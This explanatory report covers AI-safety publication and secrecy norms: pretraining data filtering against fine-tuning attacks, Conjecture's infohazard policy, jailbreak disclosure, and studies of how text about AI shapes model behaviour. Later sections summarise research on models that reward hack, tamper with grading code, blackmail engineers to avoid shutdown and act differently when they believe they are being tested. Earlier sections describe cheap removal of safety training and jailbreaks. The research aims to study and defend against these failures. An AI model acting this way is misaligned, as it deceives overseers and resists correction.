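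Developers usually make a model safe after its main training, by teaching it to refuse certain requests or by suppressing what it knows about a subject. The knowledge often remains, and someone who has the weights can bring it back by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little more on chosen text. Existing safeguards often failed after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or even a few dozen. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, instead tried to keep the model from learning the dangerous material.

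The researchers began with a list of technical terms drawn from 24,453 documents on sensitive areas of biology. A program searched the training data and flagged any document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and put back those that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

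The team then trained models from scratch with and without the filters. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, used the same design as one of the Pythia models, and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To avoid working with real weapons information, the researchers tested the models on harmless questions about related biology. A model could get 46% on the standard test by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version that didn't show the options side by side.

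On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge did not measurably suffer. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the sensitive documents for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to break it, but did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

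### What the filter cannot do

Filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they answered well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may not add much.

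Filtering training data also seems to keep models from learning facts but not behaviors. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that a model needs specific documents to learn a laboratory technique but can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text. This method protects people from misuse, but if they are right, filtering won't do much about deception or other alignment failures.

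The attack that the filtered models withstood also took fairly little computing power, about 17 hours on two high-end chips. An attacker with those chips could probably run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues thought that good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The test questions and documents they used had cost their creators more than $200,000, and real weapons information would take more expertise to assemble. They had not measured how much text an attacker would need. Their models were also weaker than other open models of the same size, and they tested factual knowledge in one field with multiple-choice questions.

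The team published its models and code but withheld the text that its filter had removed. This fits its view that good data is what an attacker lacks. But the filter's code and the original text are public, so a determined person could probably reconstruct much of the collection. Withholding it means that person still has to do the work, and it draws less attention to the material, which is roughly in line with Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard. It is also very different from EleutherAI's position in 2021 that "security through obscurity is not security".

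### EleutherAI's position in 2026

Later work has mostly supported data filtering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cited the tenfold improvement and noted that the best methods for making a trained model durably forget things still fail after several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) described choosing training data as a key way to make models safer, both as released and after tampering.

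*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins intact. The loss was greater in larger models and harder to reverse, which is encouraging for the use of filtering as models grow. However, the largest model had 3 billion parameters, and protein models may differ from chatbots in ways that matter here. The paper still describes the protection of open models as an unsolved problem.

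EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and lists safeguards for open models as one of its main areas of work. It and FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, run a program on making such models safer during their initial training. EleutherAI also continues to publish data. In June 2025 it announced the first version of the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text that other developers can use and publish with less legal risk. Biderman had told the Senate forum that many organizations wanted to be more open about their training data but feared copyright claims.

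EleutherAI still wants outsiders to be able to study AI, but its views on how to release models safely have changed. In 2021 it argued that models of a certain size were safe to publish largely unmodified. It now works on removing dangerous knowledge from models before anyone can download them.

That protection depends on other developers filtering their training data too. If even one publishes an equally capable model without filtering, people looking for dangerous knowledge can use that instead. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked that it worked.

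## Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

According to the EA Forum's page on Conjecture, most of the company's founders and early staff had been members of EleutherAI. They went from a group that discussed its research in public channels to a company that withheld results and models unless it decided to release them.

### Why the default changed

Leahy didn't see this as a complete reversal, since EleutherAI had never published everything either. He wanted time to think before each release and thought a good policy should make sharing deliberate without making it as hard as possible. Conjecture would also withhold its models by default and consult alignment researchers elsewhere before releasing one.

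Conjecture planned to do new alignment research on current kinds of AI instead of rebuilding existing models, and Leahy thought this research would almost certainly reveal ways to make AI more capable. Getting a language model to do what its user wants also makes the model more useful, as RLHF did for chatbots.

A company also had means of control that a Discord server lacked, since it could choose its staff, ask them to sign contracts, and dismiss them. Conjecture said the need for a coordinated organization was a major reason it existed, as the alternative was to give EleutherAI more computing power.

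Conjecture published its policy on July 29, 2022, after getting comments from outside researchers including Yudkowsky, Christiano and Gao. It wanted people to hold it to its own rules, and it hoped other organizations would adopt similar ones so that two groups could speak more freely, each knowing how the other treated secrets. Only reputation enforced the rules between organizations, but Conjecture thought that was enough in such a small field.

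### The levels and the people in charge

Conjecture classified each project or code repository as secret, private or public. Only specific people could know about a secret project. Private information could circulate within a group, such as the company's whole staff. Public information was open to anyone. Conjecture told employees to avoid the private level when they could, because it is hard to say exactly who belongs to a group.

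Every secret or private project had an access document, a written list of the people or groups who knew about it. The list was itself a small security risk, but without it employees could not be sure whom they were allowed to talk to.

Leahy, the chief executive, was also the infohazard coordinator and had access to every secret and private project. Employees could bring him hard cases. Conjecture thought that whoever ran the company needed to know everything it was working on or deliberately avoiding. Alfour was next in line to be coordinator, followed by Black.

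Everyone else learned only what they needed to know. Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy, and it promised to dismiss anyone, including senior executives, who leaked an infohazard on purpose. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, or Alfour would if Leahy was the suspect. Conjecture was more lenient about accidents because it wanted people to report them quickly. The rules applied only to information about AI capabilities, so they did not justify hiding something merely because it was embarrassing.

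### One project under the rules

Suppose three researchers at Conjecture are running a public interpretability study of how a language model stores facts. One of them, Priya, notices that some parts of the model reach their final form early in training. If the training program stops adjusting those parts at that point, it needs 30% less computing power.

Priya doesn't know whether this works on larger models. Under the policy, she has to assume it might be dangerous, so she talks privately to the project lead or to Leahy and asks to start a secret project. Leahy has to accept unless he can give a good reason not to. He and the lead of the new project then discuss what it covers, what anyone has already written down, who knows about it and who should. Priya moves her notes to a restricted folder, and the access document lists her, Leahy and the colleagues she has already told. The original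 study can stay public if it doesn't depend on the discovery.

From then on, the group talks about the discovery in person when it can, because writing leaves copies. Conjecture warned its staff that an online document can keep deleted text in its editing history.

Priya now needs an engineer, Tom, to test the method on a larger model. She discusses this with the project lead and then tells the other members, who can object. If anyone does, Leahy decides. If nobody does, Tom joins unless Leahy vetoes him, which Leahy is supposed to do only if he has private information that makes Tom a bad choice. Tom can't tell his girlfriend about the project unless the team adds her to the list too, because Conjecture didn't want its employees to have to decide whether they trusted all their colleagues' partners.

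At a gathering of alignment researchers, a stranger describes an idea very close to Priya's. She can listen and ask how far he has got, but she can't discuss her own work, even though she may never meet him again. Conjecture intended to delay such disclosures, but the delay could waste her effort if the stranger already knows that the method fails on large models.

Tom's tests show that the method does fail on large models, and the team wants to publish what it learned about how models store facts. Every member and Leahy must first agree to make the project private. To make it public, every member must agree again, and a "strong majority" of trusted outsiders must approve, though Conjecture didn't specify how large a majority. It was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and Wentworth as the outsiders, but had not confirmed anyone when it published the policy.

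The team could also release only part of the work. Members can agree in writing to let certain facts about a secret project circulate more widely. Those facts then become private, though, so the team would still need the outsiders' approval to put them in a paper.

### The cost of requiring agreement

Any member can block a release because every member has to agree to it. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. With the same random errors as in the earlier examples, five people who each hold a veto would wrongly block a release worth +1 about 58% of the time. Real colleagues would do better because they can talk to each other and correct mistakes.

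One reader of Conjecture's post pointed out that the more employees know a secret, the harder it becomes to share it with the rest of the company, even though a secret that many people know is already less secure. Another reader opposed deciding by consensus in any organization that has to move fast, and preferred to put one person in charge of each decision. He also expected outside reviewers to take months on reviews that should take days, and suggested that they promise to answer within a month.

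The outsiders are still a useful check because they have less reason than Priya to want her paper published, and less reason than the company to keep a valuable method secret. But they have to learn about the result to judge it, so each reviewer is one more person who could leak it.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Conjecture justified its short access lists with a calculation. If each person keeps the company's secrets with probability p, independently of everyone else, the probability that n people all do so is p^n.

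| Chance that each person keeps the secrets | All 5 people do | All 30 people do |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

If each person is 95% likely to keep a secret, a group of five will probably keep it, but a company of thirty probably won't. Conjecture chose the 95% figure as an illustration and had not measured how reliable its employees were.

The calculation assumes that one person's lapse is independent of another's, but people on the same project face the same pressures. Suppose half of all projects are stressful, and each person keeps a secret with probability 91% on those projects and 99% on the others. The average is still 95%, but the chance that thirty people all keep a secret rises from 21% to about 40%, because the lapses are concentrated in the stressful projects. If people's lapses tend to coincide, assuming independence therefore exaggerates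 the danger for large groups.

The calculation also leaves out time. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret for one year, the chance that five people all keep it for three years is only about 46%. Conjecture recognized that secrets become harder to keep as they get older and more numerous. It also thought that stressed or isolated employees were more likely to talk, and a short access list can isolate people from their friends at work. But the isolation would have to lower each person's reliability from 95% to about 73% for a group of five to be as likely to leak as a group of thirty, so the case for short lists is fairly strong even though the numbers are invented.

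A leak can also range from a vague hint at a party to working code on a public website. Both count as failures in the calculation, although the code would do far more harm.

### The five presumed infohazards

Conjecture's staff had to presume that new code, techniques and specific theories for training networks faster were dangerous to reveal. They also had to hide that Conjecture was using, or was interested in using, a published technique for faster training.

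Knowing which published technique Conjecture had picked could save an outsider a lot of work. Suppose there are 200 published methods for faster training, and most don't work well on large models. An engineer who tests one a week would need almost four years to test them all. If she hears that Conjecture has adopted one, she can test it first. Hearing that Conjecture is only interested in a method is less useful, since the company might try it and reject it, but it still gives her a better place to start. Such information would probably help a small developer more than a leading company, which can run many tests at once.

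This kind of secrecy can also keep alignment researchers ignorant. Beren Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, argued against overusing such rules in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023). He said worries about infohazards sometimes stopped people from sharing papers that were already public, so alignment researchers knew less about the state of the field. If Priya's method turned out to be in an old paper, she still couldn't ask a friend at another laboratory whether it had worked there, because asking would reveal Conjecture's interest.

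Faster training is only one way to make AI more capable. Chain-of-thought prompting, which Leahy said EleutherAI had kept quiet for a while, isn't on the list because it changes how people use a model after training. It would probably have fallen under Conjecture's broader rule that any new project that could "conceivably" lead to progress in capabilities was supposed to start as secret.

### Keeping secrets without lying about them

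Conjecture told its employees not to volunteer that they were keeping a secret. If asked directly, employees were supposed to say they were following a policy of withholding some information, and explain why. But the advice that came with the policy was that it was usually easier and safer to avoid implying that infohazards existed, and to talk about other work instead.

An employee can follow both instructions by changing the subject until someone asks a direct question. It is harder to refuse without giving something away. If Priya says "no" when a friend guesses wrongly about her work and "I can't discuss that" when he guesses correctly, he will soon figure out what she is doing. She needs to give the same answer in both cases.

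Conjecture's advice for conferences partly solves this. An employee could tell another researcher about the public projects and add that Conjecture also had private and secret ones, even if the employee wasn't working on any of them. The researcher would learn that secrets existed but not who had them. One reader suggested also preparing approved statements for employees to rehearse, so that they wouldn't have to work out mid-conversation what an answer might reveal.

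### Few criteria for what is dangerous

Another reader objected that Conjecture's policy mostly described a process. It was clear who decided whether an idea was an infohazard, but apart from the five examples, the policy gave them little help in deciding. Conjecture knew this part was unfinished and said it would write better guidelines after trying the policy for some months.

The policy's two main instructions conflicted. One, read strictly, would have made most of Conjecture's research secret, because almost any study of how language models work could conceivably help someone improve them. The other allowed employees to discuss an idea openly if it was useful for alignment and very unlikely to improve capabilities. Two careful employees could easily disagree about which instruction applied to the same idea.

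Beren proposed a much narrower test. He would accept a claim that something is infohazardous only with strong evidence that it meets all four of these conditions:

- It advances capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
- It works on real systems at scale.
- The field doesn't already know about it.
- It has no value for safety.

Priya's discovery would fail the test because at first she has no evidence that it works at scale, and she would need to keep it private for a while to find out. Even if it turned out to halve the cost of training, it would also fail because it came from research on how models store facts and may help other people study that. The last condition would therefore allow people to publish almost any alignment result, including the ones that other alignment researchers worry about most.

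An alignment researcher who replied to the essay also rejected the requirement that an idea already work at scale. He argued that if powerful AI needs a new approach, the first pieces may do nothing impressive until somebody finds the rest, just as the first parts of a rocket wouldn't have improved an airplane. He preferred to ask whether capabilities researchers would soon find the idea anyway. If so, an alignment researcher could work on something else until the capabilities researchers published it.

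Beren's own experience supports a narrow test better than his exact conditions do. He had often heard people describe an idea as extremely infohazardous, then learned that it had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. He thought people rarely checked because a literature search is tedious and they didn't plan to pursue the idea. Conjecture's process for new secret projects included a question about the form in which information about the project already existed, but it didn't require a literature search. Such a search would have been a simple way to avoid keeping useless secrets, and it wouldn't have revealed anything.

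### One executive with all the secrets

Leahy was the only person at Conjecture who was supposed to know about every project. A reader who commented on the policy worried that this would harm the company's decisions, because Leahy could not discuss all of its work with anyone. The reader suggested that at least two people should know everything. He also thought a busy coordinator would hold up research, so he proposed that Leahy answer questions about sharing private work the same day, decide on a new member of a secret project within two days, and give his view on changing a project's level within five working days.

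Anonymous critics who reviewed Conjecture in June 2023 under the name Omega were more worried about oversight, because employees who couldn't see much of the company's work would find it hard to tell whether Conjecture was itself making AI more dangerous. The critics admitted that they didn't know how serious this was, because they didn't know how much Conjecture was keeping secret.

Leahy also made the final decision when members disagreed about adding someone to a project, and he decided whether a leak was deliberate. Conjecture limited his power by holding him to the same rules as everyone else about what he could reveal from a secret project, and the company might bring in outside reviewers if he was accused of a leak. He also had to explain his verdicts on leaks, but only to people who already knew the secret. On a project with three members, an employee who thought Leahy had dismissed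 him unfairly would have had very few colleagues to turn to.

Beren warned that leaders can misuse this kind of arrangement by justifying decisions with secret reasons that nobody can question, or by keeping employees from comparing notes about bad behavior. He also thought that access to secrets easily becomes a mark of status, which Conjecture had tried to prevent by stating that a junior engineer might know things a senior one didn't. Beren said he had seen such failures, but his essay didn't name Conjecture or describe particular incidents, so it is hard to know how much of his criticism applies to the company.

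Omega also pointed out that the policy had "no legal force". The nondisclosure agreements could bind employees, but they didn't stop Leahy or a majority of the owners from changing the policy. Omega wanted Conjecture to amend its corporate charter so that an independent board would gain voting control once the company reached a certain value.

Conjecture's leaders called the review a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point. They said they had discussed their strategy with a group of potential funders more openly than almost any other alignment organization had. Their reply didn't address the criticisms of the infohazard policy.

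A for-profit company also has a commercial reason to keep a faster training method secret. The policy restricted what employees could say about such a method, but it didn't stop Conjecture from using one in its own products. Outsiders would have found it hard to tell whether Conjecture was withholding a method as an infohazard or as a trade secret.

### What happened under the policy

Conjecture published quite a lot in 2022 despite its default of secrecy. In *Conjecture*, a review of the company's first eight months, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) listed an interpretability paper, a popular post on how to think about models like GPT-3, and a post on how a capable AI might get around future interpretability tools. The company also ran an incubator for independent alignment researchers, who posted about their progress.

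Leahy and his colleagues said that most of their efforts had not made meaningful progress on alignment, and that they had spent too long polishing their research, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. They planned to publish faster and release more imperfect work to get more feedback, while keeping infohazards secret. Ben Pace, who had earlier urged them to publish their ideas so that others could evaluate them, was glad that they had done so and thought they could do more.

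The policy therefore didn't stop Conjecture from publishing. It is much harder to say whether it prevented harm. Employees weren't supposed to reveal how many secret projects there were, so an outsider can't tell whether Conjecture hid several dangerous discoveries or never made any. One reader asked for a progress report after six months, but realized that Conjecture might not be able to write one without leaking something.

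Secrecy became more of an obstacle for outsiders in 2023, when Conjecture moved to cognitive emulation, a new research program to build AI systems that reason in limited, humanlike steps that people can follow. Conjecture withheld details of the plan under its infohazard policy, and the anonymous reviewers said this made the program hard to evaluate. They suggested showing the details to a small group of trusted researchers. The policy already required something similar before publication, but Conjecture would have had to do it much earlier.

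Few other organizations followed Conjecture's example. By November 2022, many people had praised the policy, but Leahy and colleagues knew of no other organization that had publicly committed to a similar one, and of only one that had done so privately. Orthogonal linked to the policy when it announced its launch in April 2023, but the link doesn't show that Orthogonal adopted it. Conjecture had hoped that organizations with similar policies could trust each other with secrets, but this requires several organizations to have such policies.

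Conjecture later posted a lightly edited version, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), on its website, still dated July 2022. It keeps the three levels and the rules for release but drops the names of the possible outside reviewers, though another passage still refers readers to the list of "Trusted Sources" above. It also drops the promise to write better guidelines for classifying projects, and no such guidelines have been added. An outsider can't tell from it who would have approved a release or whether Conjecture ever recruited the reviewers.

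Neither version sets an expiry date for secrets. Conjecture specified who would take over as coordinator if Leahy could no longer do the job, but not who would decide whether to release its secrets if the company closed.

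## Screening single results before release

Some alignment organizations use lighter controls than MIRI or Conjecture. They consider each project or result separately, publish it if it seems safe, and remove or delay anything that doesn't. Even so, the written rules at Apollo Research and Timaeus make secrecy the default.

### Who decides, and on what grounds

Apollo Research tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behavior. In its first security policy, Apollo Research (2023) adopted the same three levels as Conjecture: public, private and secret. Every new project starts as secret, and anyone who wants to make it more open has to justify the change. But Apollo promised to actively try to publish everything it judged safe, so that AI companies could use its tools and other researchers could criticize its work. MIRI's 2018 rule usually required a specific safety benefit before a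 release, whereas Apollo requires only a judgment that the result is safe.

Apollo checks whether someone could exploit its findings about what dangerous models can do, and whether an insight into how AI works could speed up AI progress without making AI correspondingly safer. The director, Marius Hobbhahn, decides after consulting whoever proposed the project and sometimes a member of the security team. He also co-wrote the 2023 post on whether to publish interpretability research.

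Letting one person decide makes publishing easier than under Conjecture's rules, but it lets more harmful results through. With the same random errors as in the earlier examples, a single judge approves a release worth −1 about 16% of the time, while five people who each hold a veto would all approve it about 0.01% of the time. Apollo reduces this risk by keeping unclear cases private and widening access in small steps. It also screens experiments before running them, and said it would consult outside experts when the stakes were high.

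Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) kept secrecy as the starting point and added that Apollo redacts sensitive information from its publications. The document gives no count of the results that stayed private, so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. As with Conjecture, outsiders may now find it hard to tell whether a result was withheld as an infohazard or as a trade secret.

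Timaeus studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. When it launched in October 2023, a reader asked whether it would consider not publishing by default. Timaeus replied in the comments on *Announcing Timaeus* that this was already its policy and that it decided project by project. It didn't think its current projects were likely to speed up capabilities much, but acknowledged that fundamental progress in its field might. The policy may soon be out of date, since Hoogland and others from Timaeus are starting a larger organization with members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team.

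### Publishing a conclusion without the details

A researcher can often warn people about a danger without giving them everything they need to cause it. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), two of whom worked at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that investigates dangerous AI capabilities, reported removing the safeguards from an open model for less than $200. The altered model refused only about 1% of harmful requests and did as well as the original on general tests. Anyone deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know that its safeguards can be removed this cheaply.

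The team kept the altered model private so that nobody could misuse it directly, and withheld the training data and exact methods to make the work harder to repeat. Withholding the data and methods probably did little to stop skilled people, since other researchers had reported similar results with smaller models. It was more of an obstacle for people who could follow instructions but not work out the details, the group Shevlane and Dafoe thought gained most from a publication.

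Withholding details also makes a result harder to check. In *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, a Palisade researcher complained that many AI papers come without code or data, and that papers on language models often include transcripts of only selected runs. He wanted Palisade's work to be solid enough to present to the US Senate. In the 2023 case, similar findings from other groups partly made up for the missing details. It is much harder for outsiders to trust a result that only one group has found and nobody else can repeat.

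### Keeping test questions private

If a test's questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering them. Researchers can avoid this by publishing the scores and a description of the test while keeping the questions private. A biology paper, *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026), took this approach with a test called VirBench. The paper's software and the code for running the test are public, but researchers have to request the full set of questions.

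Lermen and his colleagues likewise offered their test of whether models refuse harmful requests to anyone who asked. Its core was 783 such requests in seven categories, and the paper described the test and gave some examples. Sharing on request lets other scientists look for mistakes in a test, but someone has to decide who gets a copy, and each copy adds to the risk of a leak.

Another problem with alignment tests is that a model that recognizes one may behave well only while it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic published fictional scenarios in which AI models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Its researchers later studied how to prevent this, using models whose initial training had ended before the scenarios came out (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Those models couldn't have read about the test. Newer models might have, so researchers who publish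 a good scenario may have to keep inventing new ones.

### Telling the developer first

A researcher who finds a weakness in a company's model can report it privately and publish after the company has had time to fix it. FAR.AI has done this several times. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) describes a FAR.AI test in which many leading models agreed to try to persuade simulated users of harmful ideas, such as violent extremism. FAR.AI reported the problem to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer versions of their models attempted this far less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. FAR.AI credits its report with prompting fixes at OpenAI and Google, though some of the improvement may have come from other changes to the models.

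FAR.AI also got past all the real-time safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI fixed the weakness before releasing the model, and FAR.AI planned to publish more about its testing after a waiting period.

In computer security, whoever finds a flaw usually sets a deadline for fixing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would also tell the public which product was affected within about a week of reporting a flaw, while keeping the 90-day deadline. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, and the early notice lets users know that a fix should be coming.

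AI companies have no such common rule. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, describe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) how hard it is to report a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, but researchers must first sign agreements that can stop them from ever publishing, even after the company has fixed the problem. Most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programs. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

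Anthropic has a more open channel for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar channels for other dangers. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company at once, and let researchers publish after a limited delay. The CERT Coordination Center has done this for software since 1988, and in July 2026 a group of university researchers released a tool that sends it reports of AI flaws.

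When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, telling only one company leaves the public exposed through the other companies' models. The researcher's agreement with that company may also forbid her from telling the others. Publishing immediately would let criminals use the jailbreak against all of the models. Advance notice works well only when the researcher can reach every company and eventually speak publicly.

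### Models that learn from text about AI

These policies are meant mainly to stop people from misusing a publication. But AI companies train their models on web text, including research on how AI might deceive or disobey its developers. A model might pick up the behavior researchers are warning about.

In early 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested at Anthropic whether training a model on documents about reward hacking can lead it to reward hack (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Reward hacking means doing well on the measure of success while defeating its purpose. For example, a model asked for a persuasive phone review might invent features. The researchers used Claude to write two collections of documents set in fictional worlds, one in which Claude cheated whenever it could and one in which it never did. The documents discussed cheating but didn't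 demonstrate it.

The team then trained several models further on one collection or the other and gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat. The largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on claims that Claude cheats, but fell to 3.5% when it was trained instead on claims that Claude doesn't. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, had a rate of 4.1% before this training, 7.2% after the first collection and 2.9% after the second. One other model didn't cheat more after training on the first collection, and another didn't cheat less after training on the second.

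Serious cheating was much rarer. After simple training in how to format answers, the Haiku model trained on text about cheating tried to tamper with its grading code in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for the ordinary version.

Hu and colleagues then gave the Haiku models more realistic training in how to behave. This removed the increase in tampering and almost all of the increase in deception, but sometimes left slightly higher rates of milder reward hacking. In a separate experiment, they trained models until they rarely reasoned about reward, then trained them again on tasks where cheating earned reward. Models that had earlier been trained on documents about cheating went back to reasoning about reward much more often than the others. The documents had therefore left some tendency that was not visible in the models' ordinary behavior.

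The experiment used far more text than researchers are likely to publish about any one behavior. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, about 44 million words, or 550 novels of 80,000 words each. All of the text also came together at the end of the models' initial training, where it probably had more influence than it would have had scattered across the web. Hu and colleagues didn't think their results showed an immediate danger from current models.

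### Changing what a model reads from the start

In a larger test, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues at Geodesic Research and its collaborators compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They took most of the first model from EleutherAI's earlier study of data filtering. For the second, they removed most text about AI from the training data, including stories about evil machines. They gave the third extra documents about AI systems behaving badly, and the fourth extra documents about AI systems behaving well in similar situations.

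They then tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad choice. For instance, a model might have to choose whether its successor would adopt its developers' goals or its own. About two thirds of the scenarios involved kinds of situation that the extra documents covered. The table shows how often each model made the bad choice before any further training in how to behave.

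| What the model read about AI | Scenarios the extra documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus good examples | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI from the training data improved how models behaved, so what people write about AI does seem to affect them. But the filter removed news, fiction and research together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from research. If a few alignment organizations kept all their papers private, the total amount of text about AI would hardly change.

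The extra bad examples came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or 275,000 alignment papers if each has 20,000 tokens. Hobbhahn and Räuker counted 533 safety papers for 2021. The bad examples raised the rate of bad choices by only six percentage points in the scenarios they covered, and not at all in the others. By this rough comparison, one more paper about deceptive AI is unlikely to do measurable harm by example.

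Good examples had a much larger effect, and developers can add them regardless of what alignment researchers publish. Tice and colleagues found a drop of two to four percentage points on general tests of ability. Their models were small, they trained only one model of each kind, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

### How long the effects last

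Companies train their models extensively after this first stage, so the effects matter most if they persist through that training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same later training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had read ordinary web text still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with good examples. The model with extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to recognize the behavior that later training discouraged. But when the researchers added bad examples only near the end of initial training, some of the harm lasted.

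Anthropic found similar benefits in larger models. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about admirable AI systems and on documents explaining how Claude should behave. The rate of blackmail in testing fell from 65% to 19%. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. The team suspected that a model facing an unfamiliar dilemma treats it as the opening of a dramatic story and does what AI characters usually do in fiction. Consistent with this, Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

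*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested adding such documents in a stage between initial and later training. This helped under good conditions, but small amounts of conflicting data afterward could undo the benefit. The study ran most of its tests only once. If the effects of good examples are this fragile, the effects of bad examples may be too, though the study doesn't establish that.

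Passing a safety test doesn't prove that an effect of training is gone. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on examples of bad behavior and then on examples of good behavior passed ordinary safety tests but could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the bad examples. The risk from published research is probably smaller, because those models were trained on demonstrations of bad behavior rather than descriptions of it. Still, the finding is a good reason not to rely on a single reassuring test.

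### Calls to keep threat models private

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI escapes human control. Some readers told the group not to discuss such scenarios in case AI systems imitated them. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group accepts that this can happen but argues that it usually requires very prominent training text and little or no later training. The group points out that in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, any later training aimed at behavior sharply reduced the cheating.

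That reply works well against the 2025 experiment but less well against the one by Tice and colleagues, where ordinary background text mattered and differences survived later training. But their later training was simpler than what leading companies use. It also didn't target the kinds of behavior they tested, which may explain why so much of the difference remained.

A separate worry is that published failures and test methods will teach models to avoid detection. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous* argues this, citing an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, but only 6.5% when it concluded that it was in a test. The result shows why it would be dangerous for models to recognize tests, but not that they learned to do so from published research, since a model may recognize an artificial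 scenario without having read about it.

The two worries call for different remedies. Developers can counter bad examples with better ones, but better examples won't remove what a model has learned about how a monitoring system works. Tice and colleagues thought it might be worth filtering out detailed discussions of how companies monitor a model's reasoning. That fits O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that filtering works better on facts than on behavior.

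Authors can help by adding a marker to a document, a unique string of characters that identifies it as something developers should leave out of their training data. Very little is lost, because people can still read and criticize the document. But companies have to choose to look for the marker, and most news stories, summaries and forum comments about the research won't include it. A developer would need a broader filter to catch those.

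*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested using a special symbol to teach a model to treat unsafe text as separate from its normal behavior. Misbehavior fell as the researchers increased the training text from 10 million to 300 million tokens, but rose again when they added more. Developers can't yet assume that adding more text of this kind will make a model safer.

A private forum keeps text away from companies' web crawlers, at least until somebody copies it elsewhere. It also shuts out people who might notice a mistake or suggest a defense. Some people who worry about training data would therefore keep private only the threats that nobody has discussed publicly, that take specialist knowledge to recognize, or that would be especially terrible.

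The experiments support narrow restrictions of this kind much better than general silence. An organization can publish the argument that models may cheat on safety tests and still keep next year's test questions private. Tice and colleagues were more open, releasing their test questions and about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents, including those about misaligned AI, so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work.

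## Evaluators bound by AI companies' confidentiality terms

AI companies use some models internally before releasing them and never release others. Outsiders can learn what those models can do, or how quickly they are improving, only from the companies that built them. METR, which evaluates the companies' models, gets this information by agreeing to terms that let the companies keep some of what it learns out of its reports.

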